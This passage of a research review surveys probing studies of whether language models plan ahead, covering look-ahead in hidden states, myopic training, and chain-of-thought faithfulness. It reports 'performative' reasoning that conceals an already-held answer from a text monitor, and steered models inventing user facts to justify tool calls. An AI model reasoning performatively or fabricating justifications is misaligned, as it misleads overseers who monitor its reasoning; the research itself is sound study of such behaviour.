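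Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, found that probes beat weaker baselines by larger margins. One baseline used only question length, and the other used weighted word counts. For single attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the probe's AUROC was 0.84, against 0.64 for the word counts. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, question length (0.73) beat the linear probe (0.68).

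They also compared two kinds of difficulty on competition problems that thousands of students had attempted. Probes trained on the hidden states predicted how hard the students found a problem (a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87) much better than how often the model would solve it (0.40 to 0.64). We would expect the opposite if the hidden states mainly held a forecast of the model's own reasoning. They seem more to reflect the difficulty of the question, though the probes did predict the model's failures better than the students' difficulty ratings did.

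The most informative result for reasoning models comes from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with an adjustable amount of reasoning. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the setting from low to high, the model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of the linear probe fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The result became harder to predict from the model's state before writing when the model wrote more, as we would expect if the writing helps determine the result. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information may still have been present but harder for a linear probe to extract. On the competition problems, however, the nonlinear probe did much worse than the linear one.

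### A decision before the first word

The experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues come closest to what the second view claims, because whether to call a tool is a choice rather than a measure of difficulty. The experiments used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In each example, the model receives a request and descriptions of the available tools. It reasons, then either calls a tool or does something else, such as answering directly or asking for missing information.

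A linear probe predicted the model's decision from the hidden state just before the first reasoning token. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four model-benchmark pairs, and above 0.95 in three. The reasoning that followed typically ran to hundreds of tokens, so the probe predicted the decision much further ahead than probes can predict exact words.

About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the probes were much less accurate, but their accuracy recovered to nearly perfect by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. But the information may have been elsewhere, since a state early in the reasoning mainly has to produce the next word and the model can still attend to the prompt. Dong and colleagues found a similar dip in the middle of responses when they probed for story characters and correct answers. Both dips fit the idea that most hidden states serve a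 local purpose, even if the state at the end of the prompt holds more.

The decision the probe decoded before the reasoning began matched the one it decoded at the end more than 80% of the time.

The probe has no text-only baseline. Some When2Call examples come with no tools, and in half of the BFCL design, none of the available tools fit the request. A careful reader could predict many of these decisions from the prompt. The high AUROC therefore shows that the model has matched the request to the tools before it starts reasoning, but not that it has already decided what to do.

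### Steering the decision

To find out whether the early signal affects behaviour, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed it. They averaged the hidden states before reasoning over the examples in which the model went on to call a tool (μ₊), and did the same for those in which it did not (μ₋). The difference gives a direction, which they added to the hidden state *h* at one layer:

*v* = μ₊ − μ₋

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

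A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. The table gives the share of 100 test examples in which the decision flipped at the strongest setting.

| Benchmark and push | Qwen3-4B, reasoning on | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | GLM-Z1-9B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, away from tool | 49% | 18% | 11% |
| When2Call, towards tool | 62% | 29% | 21% |
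| BFCL, away from tool | 26% | 20% | 58% |
| BFCL, towards tool | 53% | 27% | 79% |

Esakkiraja and colleagues report flipping 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. As a control, they added a direction of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it flipped none. The original direction therefore has something to do with calling tools, and its effect isn't just the result of disturbing the network.

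It is less clear that the state before the reasoning causes the decision. The researchers computed the direction from that state, but they added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote. Adding it throughout the reasoning could change the decision at any point. A direct test of the second view would change only the states before the reasoning and then let the model write without further intervention.

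The two Qwen3-4B columns also fit the view poorly. In every row, the decision flipped more often with reasoning on than with it off. If the model had already decided and the reasoning only justified the choice, turning reasoning on should have made little difference. Perhaps the reasoning builds on the push and amplifies it, or perhaps a longer text just gives the push more tokens to act on. The first explanation would mean that the written reasoning helps make the decision.

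Steering also changed the reasoning the models wrote. In one example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B explains that it can't play music. With steering, it notes the same limitation but then argues for setting the volume to 100. Two other language models, GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the responses into six types of change. On When2Call, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had pushed Qwen3-4B into a tool call. They classified 53 of these as cases where the model invented facts, values or wishes of the user to support the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it.

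Pushing the models away from using tools made them fabricate less and hesitate more. When this flipped Qwen3-4B's decisions on When2Call, its reasoning was 38% longer on average, and the judges most often described the change as extra hedging.

These results show that a model can write a fluent justification for a choice that came from outside its reasoning, but not how often this happens without steering. When no tool fits the request, there is no good argument for calling one, so a model steered into a call can hardly avoid inventing reasons. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to see rationalisation.

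### Which results conflict with a short horizon

A good text baseline can considerably reduce how far ahead probes appear to predict. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four models write 2,000 stories and probed for whether each coming event would bring a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. For at least four events ahead, the probes beat a baseline that used only how common each kind of change was. But they beat predictors that used a strong embedding model on the same text for the next event only.

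The number of events may not carry over from stories to chains of thought. But the events were 344 characters apart on average, which is several dozen tokens. So when the target was coarse, Jung and colleagues found foresight that went well beyond eight tokens and held up in a comparison with the text.

This contradicts the strict claim that hidden states hold almost nothing beyond the next few words. The tool-call results contradict it too, regardless of what could be guessed from the text, because the relevant information was easy to read from the hidden states hundreds of tokens before the model acted on it. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso) reports the same for final answers, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most of its tasks.

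The experiments on tool calls, success and length don't contradict the looser claim by Xu and colleagues, which allows for an early gist of the answer when a question is easy enough for a single pass through the model. Matching a request to a list of tools is probably that easy. Xu and colleagues' evidence against planning is strongest on Parity and Cycle, which the model can't solve without writing out the steps, and none of those experiments used such tasks.

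The results on length, progress and success mostly concern targets other than the reasoning path, so they neither support nor refute the claim that hidden states reveal the path only a short way ahead. The choice of decoding method adds to this difference. Dong and colleagues and Afzal and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so the prompt determined the entire response. With sampling, a property such as success may be stable across rollouts from the same prompt even when the wording and order of the steps vary.

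To show that a model has planned its path, a probe would have to find parts of the path in the early hidden states. In the example of the farmer's trees, the probe would have to read 25 from the hidden states before the model had written anything, and do so better than a probe on another model that had read the same problem but couldn't solve it.

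## The case that look-ahead is a by-product of training

Even if foresight is short, hidden states contain some information about text beyond the next token. Pretraining scores a language model only on how well it predicts each next token. The third view is that the information about later tokens is mostly a by-product of this training, because a probe can use whatever helps the model predict the next token to infer something about later ones.

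### The finding to be explained

This debate started with measurements by Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), who asked in *Future Lens* how much a single hidden state reveals about the next few tokens. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with 28 layers. In their example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", at offset 1, and they wanted to know whether it also contains "York", at offset 2.

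They tried four methods. The first was a linear probe that turns the hidden state directly into a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in the vocabulary. The second, also linear, predicted the last-layer hidden state GPT-J would have one or more tokens later, then applied the model's own output matrix. Tele-Lens later took a similar approach with a small network.

The third method transplants the hidden state into another run. Pal and colleagues gave GPT-J an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". At one layer, they replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token with the hidden state at "in" from the original run, and let GPT-J continue. Nothing in the new prompt concerns Madison Square Garden, so if GPT-J writes "New", the information must have come from the transplanted state. The fourth method does the same with a learned prompt made of ten trained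 vectors instead of words. These vectors are the same for every example, so they can't contain the answer to any particular one.

The learned prompt worked best. With a hidden state from a middle layer, it predicted the token at offset 2 with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a bigram baseline, which guesses from how often one token follows another. When the last token of the original text was lowercase and followed a space, as most ordinary words do, the learned prompt scored 51.9% at layer 14, compared with 19.2% for the handwritten prompts and 26.4% and 20.8% for the two linear probes.

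Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. These positions tend to be in predictable passages, where the token after next is also easier to guess, so the results make the model's foresight look better than it was.

The transplant methods also receive the real tokens between the transplanted state's position and the token being predicted. To predict "York", the new run gets "New" as well as the transplanted state, and at offset 4 it gets three real tokens. But GPT-J could often predict "York" from "New" without any transplant. The bigram baseline doesn't show how often, because it is a much weaker predictor than GPT-J. A better baseline would be GPT-J itself, given the learned prompt and "New" but no transplanted state. The linear probes get only the hidden state, without these extra tokens, which may partly explain their lower scores.

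Accuracy at offset 2 also depended strongly on how confident GPT-J was about the next token.

| GPT-J's confidence in the next token | Accuracy of the learned prompt at offset 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30% | 26% |
| 30 to 60% | 57% |
| 60 to 90% | 77% |
| 90 to 100% | 95% |

Pal and colleagues suggest trusting the method's predictions when the model is confident. In the same results, look-ahead was strongest where the text left the least choice, such as inside a fixed phrase. Long names weren't the main reason for the look-ahead, since accuracy on multi-token names was 44% at offset 2 and 37% at offset 4, similar to or slightly lower than elsewhere.

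### Drawing several tokens from a model at once

Two years later, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues at Apple (2025) made a stronger-sounding claim in *Your LLM Knows the Future*. They took the question "what is two plus two?", which a model would answer with "two plus two equals four", appended meaningless placeholder tokens, and looked at what the model predicted at each one. The right words were among the 200 most likely tokens at their positions. This is weak evidence of foresight, since it is a single example and three of the five words already appear in the question.

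The researchers then trained Tulu3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to fill in eight placeholders at once. They froze the original parameters and added small adapters that are active only at the placeholders, so the model's ordinary predictions didn't change. A small extra network chose each token taking into account the one before it, which kept the guesses consistent. After 50,000 training steps, the model could propose up to nine tokens in one pass (its ordinary next token and eight guesses). It then checked the guesses against what it would have written one token at a time, and kept those before the first mismatch.

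The table gives the average number of tokens kept per pass. A score of 1 would mean that the placeholders never helped.

| Task | 1 placeholder | 4 placeholders | 8 placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 1.48 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.54 | 2.18 | 2.38 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 1.61 | 2.31 | 2.52 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1.84 | 3.75 | 5.22 |
| HumanEval (code) | 1.86 | 3.87 | 5.35 |

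With eight placeholders, the model gained about four extra tokens per pass on mathematics and code, but only about one on factual questions. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that probes could predict further ahead in regular, structured text.

These numbers measure how many tokens one can extract from the model with light retraining. They don't show that the model had already computed those tokens. Each placeholder passes through every layer and can use attention to read all the earlier hidden states, so the model could work out "four" at the placeholder, after it has finished computing the hidden state of the last real token. A probe on that last hidden state can use only the information already in it, plus whatever the probe's own small network can compute from it.

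Samragh and colleagues argue that the model had the knowledge from the start, because tiny adapters were enough. An adapter adds the product of two narrow matrices to one of the model's large ones. Even with the narrowest possible matrices, a single column and a single row, the model gained a reasonable speed-up. This is good evidence that retraining added little and that the model's parameters already held most of the ability to produce later tokens. But the parameters are the same for every prompt, so a model can have the ability to compute "four" without having computed it yet.

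### How next-token training can produce look-ahead

A model trained only to predict the next token can still learn to look ahead. For example, it needs some information about the following word to choose reliably between "a" and "an".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied this choice in three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Using the transplant method from *Future Lens*, they found that the hidden state at the point of choice contains a forecast of the following word, and that the models pick the article that fits this word's first sound. The choice depends on more than spelling. Kim and Lee found a direction in the models' token vectors that separates vowel sounds from consonant sounds. Although they fitted it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, in Llama it correctly classified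 all 41 exceptions, such as "hour" and "university".

A probe on that hidden state would find information about offset 2, and the need to predict offset 1 is enough to explain why that information is there. This is an example of what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs.

Their rival explanation, pre-caching, is possible because the error, or loss, on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier ones. Write ℓ*ⱼ* for the loss on the prediction made at position *j*, and θ*ᵢ* for the parameters as the model uses them at position *i*. (They are the same at every position, but the separate labels show where an adjustment comes from.) The gradient, which tells training how to adjust the parameters, has two parts:

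gradient = Σ*ᵢ* ∇θ*ᵢ* ℓ*ᵢ* + Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ*₍*ⱼ*>*ᵢ*₎ ∇θ*ᵢ* ℓ*ⱼ*

The first sum adjusts the computation at each position to improve the prediction made there. The second adjusts it to improve later predictions, so only the second can directly reward pre-caching.

Wu and colleagues tested how much this second sum matters by training models without it, which they call myopic training. Later tokens in a myopic model can still use attention to read earlier hidden states, but training no longer rewards the model for storing anything in those states for later use. The myopia gap is how much higher a myopic model's loss is than an ordinary model's. A small gap means that breadcrumbs are enough, while a large gap means that pre-caching contributes substantially to the ordinary model's predictions.

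### What myopic models lose

Wu and colleagues first checked that a transformer can learn pre-caching at all. They built a task in which the model reads a sequence of random numbers *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. At most positions, it only has to repeat the current number. But with probability *p*, it must instead use the ten numbers before it:

*yₙ* = sin(10*xₙ*₋₁) + sin(10*xₙ*₋₂) + … + sin(10*xₙ*₋₁₀)

A model with two layers can do this by computing sin(10*xₙ*) at every position in the first layer and adding up the ten stored values in the second. The sine of the current number never helps with the current output, so the model stores it only for later outputs. When *p* is 0.01, about 90% of these sines are never needed.

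Ordinary training still produced this solution. Linear probes could recover sin(10*xₙ*) from the hidden states after the first layer, and they couldn't have computed it themselves, because the sine has almost no linear relationship to the number. The myopic models failed, with losses between 0.97 and 1.26, when always answering zero gives a loss of 1.26. Ordinary models had losses between 0.003 and 0.096.

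The result was very different for ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models from scratch, using the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, on 4.6 million passages of at most 64 tokens.

| Model | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05 with ordinary training and by 1.93 with myopic training. So the myopic model got about 94% of the benefit without any direct incentive to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do on natural language.

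The share fell as models grew. In a second experiment, with the Pythia family of open models, the myopia gap increased with size from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion, where pre-caching was no longer negligible. But this experiment is harder to interpret, because Wu and colleagues took models that had already gone through ordinary training and trained them further, with or without the myopic restriction. The myopic versions may have kept features that pre-caching had created earlier, which would make the gap too small. The sudden change of method may also have hurt larger models' performance more, which would exaggerate the growth. The passages were again 64 tokens long, much too short to show whether a model prepares for the end of a long chain of thought.

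The most relevant result for reasoning comes from training the same small architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got 99% of products right and the myopic model got 26%. Multiplication requires many intermediate results that help only with later digits, so preparing them early helps a model much more than preparing ahead does in average prose.

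Wu and colleagues also padded five-digit numbers with zeros to ten digits. On products of two five-digit numbers, the ordinary model's accuracy rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%. This suggests that ordinary training had taught the model to do useful computation at the padding tokens, even though predicting the next zero required none. Pre-caching could also explain why meaningless filler raised GPT-6 Astra's score on competition mathematics.

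### The cost of preparing for later tokens

If a hidden state has limited room, pre-caching information for later tokens could interfere with predicting the next one. Wu and colleagues estimated this effect in GPT-2 by training another model that read the ordinary model's hidden states for all earlier tokens but optimised only its own next prediction. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so they found no significant trade-off.

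Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, argue that the two jobs do compete. They changed the transformer so that it processes each token in two steps. The first step produces hidden states that are available to all later tokens. The second makes the prediction, and its hidden states are available only to the next 64 tokens. As a control, they trained a version that also takes two steps per token but uses the second step for both jobs. The table gives the loss on unseen text.

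| Parameters | Standard | Extra step, jobs combined | Extra step, jobs separated | Gain from separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 | 0.021 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 | 0.020 |

The separated model beat the standard one at every size, and its lead grew from 0.042 to 0.068. At the largest size, the standard model needed 2.6 times as many training tokens to catch up. But the control shows that the extra step accounts for all of the growth. Separating the jobs contributed about 0.02 at every size, which matches the penalty Wu and colleagues measured in a different way. The two jobs therefore seem to compete only mildly, and the competition didn't become stronger between 53 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

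### A third source of useless features

Besides breadcrumbs and pre-caching, a feature can get into a hidden state through circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so when it learns to compute a feature that helps at one position, it will tend to compute it at others too, whether or not it is useful there. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn use the term in their 2026 ICLR paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*.

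They separate it from the other sources by splitting the gradient into three parts. Take the hidden state *h* at position *i* in one layer. *Lⱼ* is the loss on the prediction made at position *j*. *Lⱼ*\* is the same loss, but computed while training treats *h* as a fixed number that it can't adjust. Subtracting one gradient from the other leaves only the part that passes through *h*:

direct = ∇*Lᵢ* − ∇*Lᵢ*\*

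pre-cached = Σ*ⱼ*₍*ⱼ*>*ᵢ*₎ (∇*Lⱼ* − ∇*Lⱼ*\*)

shared = Σ*ⱼ* ∇*Lⱼ*\*

The direct part changes *h* to improve the prediction of the next token, and the pre-cached part changes it to improve predictions of later tokens. The shared part doesn't pass through *h*, but it can still change *h* by adjusting parameters that the model also uses to compute it. The three parts sum exactly to the full gradient.

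A toy task called Majority shows the difference. The model reads ten random letters, such as B A C A A B A C A B. The next ten tokens repeat the most common letter, here A, or are drawn at random from the tied letters if there is a tie. During the first half, knowing which letter is most common so far doesn't help the model predict the next letter, which is random. But a hidden state that records the most common letter so far would contain information about the second half, so a probe could detect look-ahead.

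Rofin and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on this task and tested how well linear probes could read the leading letter during the first half. Some models had myopic training, which removes the pre-cached part, and some used separate parameters for the two halves, which prevents sharing between them. The probes did worst on models with both restrictions and improved when either one was lifted. In the unrestricted models, the shared part was the main influence on this feature until the tenth letter, the first point where the next token depends on the count.

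So a probe can find information about later tokens that doesn't help predict the next token and that the model didn't store for later use. This strengthens the case that look-ahead is a by-product, because finding a feature that doesn't help with the next token is no longer enough to show that the model is preparing for later ones.

The same happened in a transformer that Rofin and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its hidden states represented even the squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next, though less accurately than the others. The researchers traced the influence of each part of the gradient over the whole training run. For the irrelevant squares, the direct influence was indistinguishable from zero, the pre-cached influence was positive but small (a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 3.1), and the shared influence was larger (2.9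 to 9.9). These figures come from a single training run.

On simple children's stories, however, their results seem to conflict with those for GPT-2. A tiny language model had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found. The data and models differ, and so does the training restriction. Wu and colleagues still let later losses adjust the parameters that attention uses to extract information from earlier hidden states, while Rofin and colleagues blocked this too. Their myopic model therefore had poorly trained attention, and part of its higher loss is probably unrelated to preparation. Even so, probes could read parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from both models, so pre-caching wasn't necessary for simple syntax.

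### Which features the probes read

Myopic training shows how much pre-caching helps a model predict text, but not whether pre-caching produces the look-ahead that probes find. Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They couldn't retrace its training, so they estimated each feature's role from the finished model.

They started from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a hidden state down into a sum of a few active features chosen from thousands. For each feature in layer 15, they took passages in which it was very active, removed it at one token, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If *d*₁ is the change in the prediction of the next token and *d*₂, *d*₃ and so on are the changes for the tokens after it, then

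*Q* = (*d*₂ + *d*₃ + …) / *d*₁

A high *Q* means the feature mainly affects later predictions. Near the end of training, *Q* approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. A feature for the word "An" had a *Q* of 0.011. One for class and method definitions in code had a *Q* of about 13,700, so removing it had almost no effect on the next token.

Next, they trained linear probes to predict tokens up to five places ahead in general text, and measured how closely each feature lined up with the directions the probes relied on most. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, features with a high *Q* should have lined up best, but the correlation was negative at every distance. The probes relied more on features that serve the next token. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

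This is the most direct evidence for the third view, but it concerns what probes can read, not how much a model prepares. In the sine task, the stored value was essential for later outputs, but it hardly predicted any of them on its own because the model first had to combine it with nine others. Rofin and colleagues created a similar case with a harder version of Majority, in which the model must count only the letters that follow an "A", so it has to note at each letter whether the previous one was an "A". Myopic models couldn't learn this and got the first answer right only 76% of the time, against 99 to 100% for ordinary models. But that note alone is little help in predicting which letter will win.

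If pre-caching mostly stores ingredients like these, a probe for future tokens won't detect it, and a model that computes a great deal for later steps could still seem to have a short horizon. The short horizons that Xu and colleagues measured would then show only that hidden states rarely contain the coming words.

The measure itself also has weaknesses. *Q* is a ratio, so a feature with large effects on both the next token and later ones gets only a middling score. It also describes the finished model, in which a feature may serve a different purpose from the one that led training to create it. And a feature's alignment with a probe's main directions only indirectly measures how much the feature contributes to the probe's predictions.

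The result also may not hold for written reasoning. The experiment covered one layer of one small model, general text and at most five tokens. Features for code, mathematics and text structure were more likely than others to have an extreme *Q*, whether high or low. A chain of thought resembles such material more than average prose does. Together with the multiplication results, this suggests that pre-caching plays a larger part when a model reasons. None of these experiments used a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the reward depends on the final answer and not on each next token.

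The by-product view is also compatible with long-range look-ahead. To predict the next word of a French text, a model must represent that the text is in French, and a probe can use the same information to predict something about words hundreds of tokens later. The early signal for tool calls could have a similar origin. If a model tends to open its reasoning differently when one of the tools fits the request, the hidden state before the first word must already reflect whether one fits. Rhyme would be a clearer sign of preparation, because the word that will end a line usually has little to do with which word begins it.

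## Does a readable answer show that the model has decided?

When a probe can read a model's final answer early in the chain of thought, the answer may already be fixed, so that the remaining reasoning doesn't affect it. But the answer may also be only the most likely one so far, or one the model is about to mention as an option. The view that much is settled early is right only if the first explanation is common.

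The main evidence for early decisions comes from *Reasoning Theater*, in which Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They tested the models on four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA that requires several steps of reasoning about graduate-level science. The researchers call reasoning "performative" when the model is already strongly confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

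### Probes, forced answers and a text monitor

Tele-Lens reads one hidden state at a time, while an attention probe reads all the hidden states so far at one layer. The probe learns how much weight to give each state and uses the weighted combination to predict which option the model will end up choosing. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes on chains cut off at random points, so that the probes would work anywhere in a chain.

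Averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU chains, the best attention probe, which reads many states, was right 88% of the time, while a linear probe on a single state was right 32% of the time. Chance was 25%. Most of R1's hidden states therefore don't hold the answer in a form that a linear probe can extract, even when other states in the same chain do. Mehrafarin and Konstas found something similar when they transplanted single hidden states from chains of thought into runs where the model had to answer directly. The model then gave the right answer for only 17% of the states from Llama 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B.

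A probe with access to the whole chain so far might compute some answers itself. As a control, Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. But a probe trained on random labels will do badly on unseen questions however powerful it is, so this score is only weak evidence against that possibility. Hewitt and Liang's control was more informative because the same words appeared again in the test data.

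In forced answering, researchers cut the reasoning at some point, insert an end-of-reasoning marker and the beginning of an answer, and see which option the model ranks highest. This requires no probe. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) gives an example in which the model reasoned for 1,060 tokens on a problem about Allen's age in ten years. The right answer is 109.

| Reasoning tokens before the cut | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
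|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

The early answer, 99, is Allen's present age, so the model may have worked out every step but the last before it wrote anything. Its answer then got worse before it became correct, and the model spent the second half of the chain of thought confirming it.

For comparison, Boppana and colleagues gave the written chain up to the same point to another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked this text monitor to name the option that R1 or GPT-OSS seemed to be heading for, or to reply "N/A" if the text didn't yet indicate one. They also told it not to solve the question itself.

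### Easy questions and hard ones

On MMLU, probes and forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, and the monitor matched them only later. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. As soon as the prompt ended, the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with more than 90% confidence. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually together.

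Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the chain of thought. A difference near zero means that the probe or forced answer gained accuracy at the same rate as the monitor.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
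| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between MMLU and GPQA-Diamond is stark for R1. For GPT-OSS, however, the difference on GPQA-Diamond is still more than half of that on MMLU, so its reasoning on hard questions looks only somewhat less performative. The measure also does not capture a constant lead, so a probe that stayed ten points ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero.

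The monitor is a weak baseline for what one could predict without the hidden states, because it wasn't allowed to use its own knowledge. A capable model that saw only an MMLU question would often pick the same option as R1, because both would be right. *Why2Speak* reports that, before any reasoning, probes for a model's decision only modestly outperform a simple classifier trained on the prompt's text. The gap on MMLU therefore shows that the chain doesn't state an answer that the hidden states contain, but that answer may still have been easy to guess from the question.

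Forced answers avoid this objection, because the model itself produces them. On many MMLU questions, R1 clearly could have answered at once.

### Being able to answer and having decided

A model that can answer now may still change its answer later. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) therefore distinguishes the correct answer, the answer the model eventually gives, and the answer it prefers at a particular moment. It defines commitment as the first point where the model prefers its eventual answer by a sufficient margin and its preference never changes again. Researchers can identify this point only after the reasoning chain has ended.

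The distinction matters a great deal in Dalton (2026), *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton had three training stages of the open model Olmo-3-7B add four-digit and six-digit numbers, then cut their reasoning chains at many points and forced an answer at each. The models could often give the right sum straight after the prompt. Accuracy then fell sharply, stayed low or unstable through much of the chain, and recovered near the end. Halfway through, at most 19% of chains in any condition had reached a point after which every forced answer was right. At 80% of the way through, the figure was at most 44%.

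Some of this dip probably comes from the method. A model interrupted while adding the tens column may give the result for that column instead of the whole sum. Dalton concludes only that an answer available early doesn't show a lasting decision, not that the model had forgotten the answer. Dalton also counted chains that ended in a wrong answer, which could never qualify.

Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90% throughout 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains (41%) and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 (24%). These chains are the best candidates for decisions made before the reasoning, but they are a minority even on MMLU, a benchmark that favours early answers.

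They also looked for places where the chain changes course, such as backtracking, sudden realisation or reconsideration. R1 averaged 0.020 of these per step in chains where the probe stayed confident and 0.045 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. The abstract says that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's confidence, but these rates differ only by a factor of about two.

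Within a single chain, reconsiderations were not consistently linked to shifts in the probe's confidence. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift as elsewhere. This pattern didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS the reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts. The results also varied with the length of the window. A "wait" in the text is therefore a sign of uncertainty about the question, but it doesn't reliably show when the model's preference changed.

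### Finding the point of commitment

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to look for a single point at which a model settles. They cut each chain after every sentence and recorded the model's answer and its confidence, *pᵢ*, after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary, *i*\*, is the sentence that brings the largest rise in confidence:

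*i*\* = the *i* for which *pᵢ* − *pᵢ*₋₁ is largest

Suppose confidence is 0.20 before the reasoning and 0.25, 0.22, 0.90 and 0.93 after the first four sentences. The boundary is then the third sentence.

Every chain has a largest rise, so this rule would find a boundary even if confidence grew smoothly. But in 3,119 chains that GPT-OSS-20B wrote on the MATH-500 problems, the growth was not smooth, and the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model was sometimes fairly confident of an answer before the boundary and later dropped it, while confidence in the final answer stayed high after the boundary.

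Where the boundary fell depended heavily on the model. Google's Gemma 4 26B usually reached it after 13 to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues. However, Scalena's team had excluded every chain where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. The first filter removes the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the earliest answers.

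To test whether the text after the boundary matters, Scalena and colleagues altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary and removed the rest of the chain, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. With half the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The comparison is uneven, since only the runs with late changes kept an intact derivation of the answer. The late text also had some influence, since changing half its numbers altered 28% of the answers.

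Cutting a chain after every sentence takes too much compute for everyday use, so Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to detect the boundary from hidden states. Each probe classifies every sentence as showing no guess, a temporary guess or the final answer, and fires after two consecutive sentences are classified as showing the final answer. They trained the probes on MATH-500 and also tested them on AIME, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond.

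| Model | Test problems | Detected | Fired too soon | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Other three sets | 69 to 97% | 3 to 20% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Other three sets | 98 to 99% | 0% | 1 to 2% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other three sets | 78 to 98% | 0 to 21% | 0 to 2% |

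The detection rates make the probes look more precise than they are. On MATH-500, they fired on exactly the right sentence in only 4 to 27% of chains, and the median delay was 9 to 30% of the chain. Firing late only wastes tokens, but firing too soon can cut off reasoning that would have changed the answer. On unfamiliar problems, this happened in up to about a fifth of chains.

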